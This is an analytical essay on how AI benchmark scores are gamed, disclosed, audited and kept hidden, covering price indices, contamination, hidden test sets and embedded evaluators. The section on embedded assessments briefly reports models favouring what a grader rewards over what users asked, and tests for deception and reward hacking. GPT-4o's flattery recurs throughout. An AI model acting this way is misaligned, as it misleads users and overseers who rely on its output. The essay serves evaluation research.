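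The economists Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson think statistical agencies should experiment with using benchmark scores to adjust prices. In Brookings' *Counting AI*, they argue that official figures miss much of what AI adds to the economy. When a company adds an AI feature to existing software without changing the price, the customer gets more for the same money, but the price index stays the same. They suggest that the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Bureau of Economic Analysis could use benchmark scores, reliability measures, user satisfaction ratings or usage data as evidence of changes in quality.

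Using benchmark scores to adjust prices requires a way to convert a higher score into a lower price, and this step caused most of the trouble for Barbarino and colleagues and for Zhu. Satisfaction ratings have their own weaknesses, since a price index that relied on ratings like the ones OpenAI used for GPT-4o could have counted the model's flattery as an improvement.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has already explored something similar for cloud computing, where companies rent computers by the hour. In 2023 its economists Steven Sawyer and Christopher O'Bryan tested hedonic regressions for the producer price index, which tracks the prices that businesses receive. One of their measures of quality was a cloud provider's own performance benchmark. The provider chooses what such a benchmark measures, so an agency that adopted it would let the seller define quality. Zhu describes this work as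 an exploration that the Bureau might put into practice later.

### The 2026 revision of software prices

In 2026, BEA changed how it measures software prices, but the new method does not use AI benchmarks. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced in June that the consumer price index for software and accessories would be replaced by a combination of that index and two producer price indices, one for game publishing and one for web hosting and related services.

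The agency's stated reason was to "better reflect the composition of products" in the category. BEA (2026) repeated that explanation in August, again without mentioning a quality adjustment. The revised figures came out on 30 September and go back to the start of 2021, according to BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates* (2026).

The revision therefore addressed the mismatch between baskets, the first problem that Barbarino and colleagues had raised, but not the quality of AI software. It only partly fixed the mismatch, because the consumer price index is still one of the three inputs, so flash drives still affect the official price of software that people download.

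BEA changed its methods for investment advice and legal services at the same time. Before the release, analysts expected the three changes together to lower core inflation by about 0.2 percentage points, according to Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better*. Core inflation had been 3.4% in the year to May. Axios called the changes "entirely defensible on technical grounds". The old method for investment advice, for example, could count a rise in the stock market as a rise in the price of advice, because advisers often charge a percentage of the money they manage.

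The timing still invited suspicion about official motives, which Austrian critics have long held. President Trump had been demanding lower interest rates, which are easier to justify when inflation is low. Less than a year earlier, he had fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. Stephen Miran, one of the three economists behind the Federal Reserve note, had also criticised the measurement of investment fees in a December speech, while he was a Federal Reserve governor.

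Vikas Patel of Employ America, a liberal think tank, urged BEA to be more open about the timing of the changes, the weights and the revisions to past data. BEA's preview had named the three software indices but not their weights. Patel also wanted BEA to look just as closely at categories with similar problems that it had left unchanged. He didn't accuse BEA of manipulating the figures.

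## What would disclosure by developers and index publishers prevent?

Patel wanted BEA to publish its weights because outsiders can't check a number without knowing how the agency calculated it. To check a capability index, they need to know both the publisher's formula and how developers obtained the scores, which the publisher often doesn't know either.

### What developers could reveal

| What the developer reveals | What it would expose | Could an outsider check it? |
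|---|---|---|
| Overlap between training data and test questions | Contamination | Rarely, because this requires the training data |
| Number of variants tested before release | A lucky result presented as a typical one | Only for tests on someone else's site, such as LM Arena |
| Test setup, including prompts, tools and reasoning budget | A score that depends on special conditions | Usually, by repeating the test on the released model |
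| Results left out | A flattering choice of benchmarks | Partly, by running the missing public benchmarks |

In 2023, OpenAI published an overlap check for GPT-4 that searched the training data for three random 50-character strings from each test question. A search like this finds copied questions but can miss reworded ones. In the same year, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on paraphrased MMLU questions. Its score rose from about 55% to 86%, close to GPT-4's, and the usual overlap checks didn't catch the paraphrases. A developer could therefore truthfully report no overlap for a badly contaminated model.

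Disclosing the number of variants tested would help readers allow for luck. If a rating has a standard error of 6 points and all the variants are equally good, the highest-rated of 5 will be overrated by about 7 points on average, and the highest-rated of 100 by about 15. But developers would need a common rule for counting variants. A company might save hundreds of versions of a model during one training run and could count them as one variant or as hundreds.

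Disclosing the test setup would prevent mistakes such as comparing ARC-AGI-3 scores from different setups. The setup is also the easiest item to check, because anyone willing to pay for the computing time can repeat the test, unless the developer used tools it doesn't sell. Repeating a test on the released model would also expose a case like Llama 4 Maverick, where the version with the high rating wasn't the one people could download.

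Omitted results are harder to find, because outsiders can't tell which internal tests a company ran. Medicine had a similar problem with unpublished drug trials, and since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers didn't register before enrolling patients. An AI developer could name its benchmarks before it finishes training a model. This would prevent it from choosing the most flattering ones afterwards, but it would also give its engineers a list of targets.

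A developer could disclose all four items honestly and still have neglected everything the benchmarks leave out. To reveal that neglect, it would have to say how it divided its staff and computing power between different improvements, which companies treat as a trade secret. Sometimes the developer itself doesn't know what it has neglected. OpenAI couldn't have disclosed a bad flattery score for GPT-4o, because its release process had no test for flattery.

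### What index publishers could reveal

A publisher can list the benchmarks in its index, their weights and who ran each test. Readers can then recalculate the index with different weights or without developers' self-reported scores.

Error ranges show whether a lead could be luck. If a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way, treating the questions as a random sample of all similar ones. In its report AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) analysed 22 leading models' results on three benchmarks. It found that a statistical method called a generalised linear mixed model often measures this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. Error ranges don't reveal tailoring, because a model that has memorised every answer will score close to 100% each time, with a very narrow range.

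Publishers can also show how the results change when they drop a benchmark. Suppose model A averages 60% across ten benchmarks and model B averages 58%, but on one of the ten A scores 90% and B scores 60%. Without that benchmark, B leads with 57.8% to A's 56.7%. Customers can then see that A's lead depends on a single test, though this doesn't prove that A's developer tailored the model to it, since A may just be good at that kind of work. Publishers should report changes in the gaps between models as well as in their order, because dropping six benchmarks barely affected Zhu's ranking but greatly slowed the fall in prices he estimated.

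### Can a publisher keep its formula secret?

Developers can use published weights to see which scores are most worth raising. Hiding the weights gives little protection if the scores are public. An index that averages nine scores has only eight unknown weights, because the weights must add up to 100%. Anyone who has the nine scores and the index value for eight models can usually find the weights by solving eight equations. Data from a few more models would compensate for rounding.

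The publisher would therefore have to hide the scores as well. Customers would get one number per model and could not tell whether the publisher had favoured a company that pays it. Mueller complained that statisticians decide what counts as quality, and a secret formula would give an index publisher the same power with much less scrutiny.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its formulas, the weights of its spending categories and the list of items that get a hedonic adjustment, but keeps the sampled shops and products confidential. Under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002, staff who reveal information that the Bureau collected under a promise of confidentiality face up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

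The rule exists to protect the businesses that supply the data, not to prevent gaming. Shops take part voluntarily, and many would refuse if competitors or other government departments could see their answers. As a side effect, the rule makes it hard to design a product for the index. The price collectors ask shops for their help, so a shop knows it is in the sample, but a manufacturer doesn't know which of its products they have chosen.

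An AI index publisher could copy the arrangement by publishing its formula and keeping some of its questions secret. But it couldn't hide which products it measures, because the purpose of the index is to score models by name.

### What happened when people in Kenya learned the rule

A field experiment in Kenya gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a measure loses when people know exactly how it works. Many Kenyans borrow money through phone apps that judge applicants by how they use their phones, and borrowers have learned to change their habits to get larger loans. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built an app that imitated these, and 1,557 people tested it. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid cash rewards instead.

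In the main part of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, then about 10 dollars, if the app predicted that they had a high income. Other challenges rewarded people for using their phones as an intelligent person or a very active phone user would. Some participants learned only which trait the app predicted. Others saw the exact rule and got a calculator that showed how much they would earn if they behaved differently. The standard rule for income added about 0.6 cents for each call made and deducted about 0.4 cents for each text sent.

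People who saw this rule made about 12 more calls a week than in ordinary weeks and sent about 16 fewer texts, as the rule encouraged. People who had to guess made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts, which would have reduced their reward. Behaviour varied so much from week to week that any of these changes could be due to chance.

Björkegren and colleagues designed a second rule that accounted for manipulation. They had first paid people to change one habit at a time, to find out which habits were easy to change. Each additional cent per text led to about 25 more texts, while each additional cent per weekend call to someone outside a person's contacts led to only about one more call. In the second rule for income, they therefore cut the deduction for each text from 0.4 to 0.1 cents but kept most of the reward for these calls.

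According to the revised paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), disclosure made the standard rule's predictions 17% worse on average, but the manipulation-resistant rule's only 6% worse. The 2020 version put the standard rule's loss at 23%. The revision also estimates that replacing the best secret rule with the best public one would reduce accuracy by less than 8%. If AI indices behaved similarly, that loss might be acceptable in exchange for letting everyone check the formula.

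There are good reasons to expect a different result for AI. Each challenge lasted only a week and the rewards were small, whereas a developer can spend months and millions of dollars on a benchmark. The phone data were also a poor guide to income to begin with, explaining only about 2% of the variation. Finally, the experiment covered pure gaming, since sending fewer texts doesn't make anybody richer, but training a model on maths problems can make it better at maths.

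Much of the damage comes from differences in people's ability to game the rule. If everyone sent 16 fewer texts, the app could still tell them apart just as well, but Björkegren and colleagues estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. Unequal preparation by AI developers distorts a ranking in the same way.

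Lenders usually keep their rules secret and refit them when borrowers work them out. An index publisher similarly replaces a benchmark that has become too easy to game. Björkegren and colleagues simulated refitting in a case they had chosen to show how it can fail. When they used only the most recent data, the rule alternated between giving one easily changed habit too much weight and too little. The rule refitted on all past data took more than a thousand rounds to approach the accuracy that a rule designed to resist manipulation had from the start.

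### Giving less weight to a measure that people can game

Frankel and Kartik (2022) proved a more general version of this idea in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. When people can manipulate a measure, relying on it more heavily gives them more reason to manipulate it, which makes it less informative. A decision maker should therefore commit in advance to giving the measure less weight than the data seem to justify.

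A simple version of their model has two equations:

score = ability + weight × gaming skill

estimated ability = weight × score

Each quantity is measured from its average. The weight appears in the first equation because people put more effort into gaming when the score counts for more. If ability and gaming skill are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error of the estimate is (1 − weight)² + weight⁴. The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences in ability, and the second is the error from gaming.

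| How the decision maker chooses the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fit it to data from before anyone gamed the score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Refit it until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the weight with the smallest error | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The naive fit in the second row does no better than ignoring the score. Refitting helps a great deal but still leaves the weight too high. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely worsens the fit, because 0.68 is the weight that best fits the scores people produce when it is used. Lowering it also discourages gaming, which makes the scores more accurate.

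A publisher will find it hard to keep to the lower weight of 0.59. Developers game less at that weight, so the best weight for the resulting scores is about 0.74. Switching to 0.74 gives the publisher a better estimate once, but developers will expect the same next time and go back to gaming. Publishing the formula makes it harder to switch, so in this respect disclosure protects the index.

To apply the result, an index publisher would need to know how easily developers can game each benchmark. It could ask engineers what it would cost to raise each score by five points without making the model more useful. Björkegren and colleagues tried something similar when they asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for changing their phone habits. The costs implied by these predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with those from the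 experiment, although the respondents thought that changing habits would be easier than it was.

Haupt and colleagues' formula gives more weight to questions on which scores respond readily to effort, whereas Frankel and Kartik advise giving them less. Haupt and colleagues assume that the effort produces something valuable, while Frankel and Kartik assume that it only distorts the score. A publisher who sees a score rise quickly has to find out which assumption holds before changing the weight.

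### What governments ask for

American guidance on benchmark testing is voluntary. A developer faces no penalty for ignoring it, though a large customer could require it in a contract. In early 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, AI 800-2, which covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST wrote that consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge".

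NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, issued a best-practice document in July. It doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to test AI agents that use tools and carry out long tasks. Many of its practices apply to agents too, but it refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents for the extra difficulties, such as the design of the software around the model. Coding and command-line tasks for such agents make up 40% of Artificial Analysis' current index.

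The European Union's AI Act requires more disclosure, but mostly to regulators. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. The official template calls for large companies to name their main datasets and the top 10% of the websites they scraped, by amount of content taken. This information is far too coarse to show whether a particular benchmark's answers were in the data.

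The Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Companies that sign it fill in a standard form about each model and its training, and the European Commission's AI Office can request that form. For the most capable models, they also send the AI Office a report on serious risks, with evaluation results and samples of the model's answers, and normally bring in independent evaluators. The public gets a summary at most. The evaluations concern dangers such as help with biological weapons, so the code would do little to stop a company from advertising an inflated coding score.

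### Letting outsiders into the companies

Outsiders cannot verify most of what developers could disclose, so giving independent evaluators access could make a real difference. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, September 2026) reported that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company couldn't veto METR's conclusions. But it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

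Those removals were extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers that the redactions had happened and which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, but readers still have to take those conclusions partly on trust.

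OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. In September, chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the programme didn't keep that promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

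Disclosure terms differ between organisations. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

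OpenAI didn't ask any of the four organisations to check its benchmark scores, but some of their work is closely related. According to Apollo Research, its earlier work with OpenAI showed that, as training continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what the user asked for. This is a form of tailoring by the model itself. For its new assessment, Apollo will see selected training data and evaluation results, the same kinds of material needed to look for contamination.

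*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce, but it approves the staff and decides which requests for access to grant. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

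The agreement also forbids Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A variant that a company tests and then abandons would normally fall into this category. Under these terms, an evaluator who discovered that a company had tried 27 variants and released only the highest scorer couldn't publish the other 26 scores.

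## What would hidden tests and held-out attributes prevent?

An evaluator without inside access to an AI company can still test its models on questions the company hasn't seen. Held-out items are unpublished questions that test the same ability as a published benchmark, such as a new set of maths problems at the same level. Held-out attributes are abilities or qualities that an evaluator assesses without telling developers in advance. For example, when developers expect only maths questions, an evaluator might also test whether a model admits when it doesn't know an answer.

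Suppose three developers prepare for the same maths benchmark. One trains its model on the benchmark's own questions, another trains on thousands of similar ones, and the third tries to improve its model in general. Their results might look like this:

| How the developer prepared | Published maths questions | Hidden maths questions | Unannounced test of admitting ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised the published questions | 90% | 65% | 60% |
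| Practised on similar questions | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Improved the model in general | 85% | 85% | 80% |

The hidden maths questions expose memorised answers, but the model that practised still ranks first. That ranking is fair for maths, because the model can solve the problems. A customer who needs to know when to distrust an answer would still be better off with the model that improved in general, and only the unannounced test shows this. Fuel meters in European cars similarly record fuel use in the everyday driving that a laboratory test leaves out.

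### When does secrecy help?

Keeping a test secret doesn't always make people prepare more broadly. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares exams to speed traps. If the police patrol only a few roads and drivers don't know which, the risk of a fine may be too small to slow anybody down. Announcing the locations at least makes drivers slow down on those roads. Secrecy works better with more patrols or higher fines, because drivers then slow down everywhere.

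The same reasoning applies to a course with 100 topics and an exam that covers 20 of them. Suppose a student earns a reward of 10 for each tested topic they have learned. If the teacher keeps the selection secret, learning a topic is worth 2 on average. A quick student who needs 1 unit of effort per topic learns all 100, while a slow student who needs 5 learns none. If the teacher announces the 20 topics, both students learn only those 20. Lazear therefore recommends announcing the exact requirements to people who find learning hard and setting a vaguer standard for more able students.

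For AI, this means that an evaluator has to test enough attributes, or attach enough importance to the results, to make preparing for all of them worthwhile. A company with thousands of staff might work on 50 attributes if it knows that an evaluator will check 10 of them but not which 10. A small start-up might work on only 10 either way, and a short published list would at least direct its effort to the attributes that matter most.

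An evaluator can also publish what it tests and keep the weights uncertain. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace this idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who in 1830 wanted to keep civil service candidates from knowing which part of the syllabus their exam would cover. They also describe how American law schools responded to the U.S. News rankings, which used a published formula that gave 25% of the weight to selectivity and 20% to graduates' success in finding work. Some schools cut their full-time places to raise the median entrance score, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates.

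In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer doesn't. If the employer publishes the weights, the worker puts too much effort into the easier task. The employer can instead announce two possible sets of weights and commit to choosing between them at random, without telling the worker which one will apply.

Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between coding and writing. Each unit raises the coding score by 1.1 points or the writing score by 1 point. The evaluator will toss a coin to decide which subject gets 80% of the weight and which gets 20%.

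| How the developer divides its effort | Result if coding gets 80% | Result if writing gets 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on coding | 8.8 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Half on each | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.25 |

If the evaluator published equal weights, the developer would put everything into coding and score 5.5. Under the coin toss, the same choice might result in a score of only 2.2. A cautious developer will work on both subjects, accepting a slightly lower average to avoid that risk.

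Ederer and colleagues prove that some published formula does better than random weights if the worker doesn't know which task is easier or isn't cautious enough, or if the employer cares little about balance. Random weights do better when, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the worker is very cautious and the measurements contain little noise.

AI developers may not be cautious enough for random weights to discourage them from specialising. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* assumed that a developer is rewarded only for coming first. If a developer needs 7 points to come first in the coding and writing example, one that works only on coding wins half the time, and one that divides its effort never wins. Random weights would then encourage developers to specialise. Random weights are better suited to a market in which customers avoid products with serious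 weaknesses.

### How evaluators hide their questions

ARC Prize keeps two hidden sets of ARC-AGI tasks, one semi-private and one fully private. The ARC Prize Foundation scores commercial models on the semi-private set, according to its *ARC Prize Verified*. These models run on their developers' servers, so every test sends the tasks to the company that has most to gain from seeing them. The foundation requires companies to agree not to keep the data, and it turns off web search during tests because a search could put a task on the internet. Only a few trusted parties can access the fully private set, which the foundation uses for a competition.

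The foundation acknowledges that semi-private tasks may leak over time, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores. Developers can practise on the public tasks, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. But the gap will also narrow when models can solve nearly all the tasks in both sets.

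Epoch AI's FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when a developer pays for a hidden test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on it, while other models scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). It then emerged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch's associate director apologised.

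Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch could test any company's models on them, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else. In the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the forum post that started the dispute, Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. A company could keep such a promise and still use the problems to choose between versions of a model.

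Epoch responded by setting aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This prevents a model from memorising Epoch's solutions, but a company could still work out the answers or practise on similar problems. Epoch protects the hardest tier better, because OpenAI has neither the questions nor the solutions for that tier's 20 held-out problems.

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) published 731 of the 1,865 coding tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro*, kept the 276 commercial tasks private and held out the other 858 to check later whether developers had tailored models to the public tasks. The held-out tasks suit this check better than the commercial ones because they resemble the public tasks but come from different open-source projects. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, results on the held-out set won't appear on the public leaderboards, so the check may work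 well for Scale AI, but customers won't see the results there.

Epoch AI has a benchmark that doesn't need secrecy. It consists of published maths problems, associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, that nobody had solved when the benchmark began in August 2026, so models couldn't have memorised the solutions. By the end of October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, all after the latest published training-data cutoff of any model Epoch had tested. But a problem can't be used once it has been solved. The approach also works only where a tester can check an answer without already knowing it, which rules out most office work.

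### How a hidden set wears out

A hidden test can become less reliable even if nobody leaks a question, because developers can learn something about the answers from every score. Suppose a test has 400 true-or-false questions, and the evaluator reports the exact score for each set of answers. A developer who knows nothing about the subject can submit 400 sets of random answers, most of which will score a little above or below 50%. The developer then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and takes the majority answer to each question across all the sets. The developer will now score about 79% on this test, but still only 50% on new questions.

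A company does something similar, perhaps without meaning to, when it submits a new version of its model every week and keeps the changes that raised its score. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore tells companies not to use its evaluations as a development tool.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to make hidden data last longer in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They built on research into privacy, where the aim is to answer questions about a database without revealing much about any one record. Applied to benchmarks, their method, called Thresholdout, would work as follows:

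1. The evaluator scores the model on both public and hidden questions.
2. If the scores are close, the evaluator reports only the public score, which the developer could have calculated anyway.
3. If the scores are further apart than a set threshold, the evaluator reports the hidden score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering.

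The evaluator also adds a little noise when comparing the scores, so that a developer can't learn much from whether a result falls above or below the threshold.

In the true-or-false example, suppose there are also 400 public questions and the threshold is 10 points. Only about two of the 400 random submissions would exceed the threshold by chance, and the developer would learn almost nothing from the rest. The method also needs a budget, because the developer could try to force an answer by answering the public questions correctly and the hidden ones at random. If the budget allows 20 such answers, the majority vote would reach only about 57%, even without the noise.

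With a threshold of 10 points, however, a developer that has inflated its public score by 8 points will usually get that inflated score back. A larger test, with 4,000 questions in each set, would give the same protection against random submissions at a threshold of about 3 points. A badly contaminated public benchmark would also use up the budget quickly, because most models would show a large gap.

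*The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of misleading results the method can handle grows only with the square of the hidden set's size, so doubling the set would allow about four times as many. It proposes revealing even less by giving only yes-or-no answers. An index publisher could similarly say only whether a model's hidden score was within five points of its public one. Customers would still learn whether to trust the public score, but developers would get much less information for tailoring their models to the hidden test.

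### How many questions does an audit need?

An audit has to be large enough to distinguish a real gap from luck. Suppose the public and hidden questions are equally difficult and a model scores around 70%. The number of questions needed in each set is approximately:

questions = 7.85 × (public variance + hidden variance) / gap²

The variance is the share of correct answers times the share of wrong ones, or 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The factor of 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a gap when there is none (95% confidence) and an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (80% power). For a 5-point gap, the auditor needs 7.85 × 2 × 0.21 / 0.05², or about 1,300 questions in each set.

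| Gap to detect | Questions needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 10 points | About 330 |
| 5 points | About 1,300 |
| 3 points | About 3,700 |
| 2 points | About 8,200 |

With 400 questions in each set, a gap must exceed about 6 points to be statistically significant, so an auditor would miss a true 5-point gap about two-thirds of the time.

Most hidden sets are much smaller than this. The semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Before verifying an outside entry, the foundation expects its public and semi-private scores to be within 3 points. If both sets were random samples of 120 tasks and the entry scored around 70%, chance alone would produce a larger difference more than half the time. The foundation matches the difficulty of the two sets closely, which reduces the problem, but an honest entry could still fail the check.

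FrontierMath has the same difficulty. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions it didn't have. In the hardest tier, the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The easier tiers had only 53 held-out solutions, so a gap there would have to be about 15 points to be significant.

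The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. The 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro come from 11 projects, and Scale Labs found that models did consistently badly on some and much better on others. If results within a project have a correlation of even 0.05, the 731 tasks provide about as much information as 170 independent ones. Adding projects would add more information than adding tasks from the same projects.

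Even a statistically significant gap doesn't prove tailoring, because the hidden questions may be harder. Morph, an AI coding vendor, reports that Muse Spark 1.1 leads both of Scale AI's leaderboards, with 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the commercial ones. That 10-point gap is about twice Claude Opus 4.1's in 2025. But on the logit scale that Epoch uses for its index, Muse Spark's gap is 0.41, between Opus 4.1's 0.30 and GPT-5's 0.54, so these figures don't show that tailoring has increased.

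The best solution is to write all the questions first and then choose at random which to publish. Any large gap between a model's scores on the published and hidden questions must then come from chance or from something that happened after publication. If the questions already exist, an auditor can compare two models' gaps, since harder hidden questions should lower both models' scores. When the two models' results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 5-point difference between their gaps again takes about 1,300 questions in each set.

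### Who checks the hidden questions?

Hidden questions can contain mistakes that outsiders cannot find. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 and has made only 12 of the problems public. While evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro, it found faults in two of the hardest problems (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Scores rose for every model, but Mantell and Stewart report that the ranking stayed similar.

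Publishing a test's questions lets other people look for mistakes in them. In July 2026 OpenAI audited the public part of SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended only months earlier. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

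The best score on those tasks had reached 80.3%, so models must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks. Some tests were lax enough to pass incomplete fixes. On other tasks, a model could have guessed or remembered details missing from the instructions. Scale AI's hidden tasks may well have similar faults, but outsiders can't count them.

A publisher can reduce this problem by releasing old questions once it has replaced them. Before a test, it can also post a digital fingerprint of the hidden questions, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered a question. When the questions become public, anyone can use it to check that the publisher didn't change them after seeing the results. Neither step helps customers who have to choose a model now, so an independent reviewer should see the current questions under a confidentiality agreement.

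The reviewer's independence matters because the organisations that hold hidden questions often depend on AI companies for money. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Scale AI sells training data to developers, and Meta, whose models appear on Scale's leaderboard, bought a 49% stake in the company in 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation also accepts donations from AI companies, but it publicly names its donors and gives them no access to hidden tasks. Its staff and board members must stay out of decisions about any company in which they have a personal interest. A panel of three academics reviews its methods, but not every result.

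Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page offers paid access to the programs that check solutions to its separate collection of unsolved research problems. Epoch promises to give every buyer the same access and not to sell exclusive rights. Epoch still depends on AI companies, but no company gets an advantage that its rivals can't buy.

Leaks are easier to prevent when a developer publishes its model's weights, because an evaluator can run the model on its own computers without showing the developer the questions. Testing a closed model normally requires sending the questions to the developer's servers, and outsiders can't easily verify a promise to delete them. A hidden set could therefore remain secret for years if the evaluator used it only on open-weight models.

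### Drawing attributes from a published list

Completely unannounced attributes raise a fairness problem. A developer whose model dropped in a ranking because of a surprise test of Welsh poetry could reasonably object that its customers don't need that skill. A publisher could also choose an attribute because it knew a particular company would do badly on it.

Random draws from a published list would answer both objections. An index publisher could list 40 attributes, explain what counts as good performance on each, and invite customers and developers to comment. Every three months it would draw five of them and write new questions. Developers would know all 40 attributes but not which five would be tested next. The Bureau of Labor Statistics similarly publishes its methods for measuring prices but keeps its sample confidential.

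The publisher should hold the draw in public, and only after developers have submitted the versions of their models that customers will use. Otherwise a company could suspect the publisher of choosing the five attributes itself, or spend the weeks before submission preparing for them. Each draw should also be from all 40 attributes. If the publisher never repeated an attribute until it had tested the whole list, developers could rule out the ones already used, and they would know the last five in advance. With all 40 in every draw, an attribute has a 12.5% chance of being selected each time and about a 41% chance of being selected at least once in a year.

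Testing a few attributes thoroughly also makes better use of a limited budget. If a publisher can afford 6,500 new questions and spreads them over 40 attributes, each attribute gets about 160. Two models scoring around 70% would then have to differ by about 10 points for the difference to be significant. With 1,300 questions on each of five attributes, a difference of about 3.5 points would be enough. In a related argument about policing, *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that random periods of intense surveillance can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime.

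Lazear's condition still applies. If an attribute has a one-in-eight chance of selection, a good result on it has to be worth at least eight times the cost of preparing for it, or developers won't prepare. If a publisher gave the draw only a small weight in its index, developers might ignore the whole list.

Random selection also adds luck to the ranking. If a model's scores on the 40 attributes typically vary by 10 points around their average, the average of five randomly drawn attributes will typically be about 4 points too high or too low. The draw is therefore more useful for finding neglected qualities than for ranking two similar models. A publisher could report the five results without counting them in the ranking, but developers would then have less reason to care about them unless customers read them.

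The draw protects only the qualities on the list. A list written before April 2025 might well have left out flattery, the fault that OpenAI's own tests missed in GPT-4o. The publisher could add one surprise attribute to each round and report it separately, so that an odd choice couldn't lower a company's ranking. If testing that attribute revealed a serious fault, the publisher could add it to the list for the next draw.
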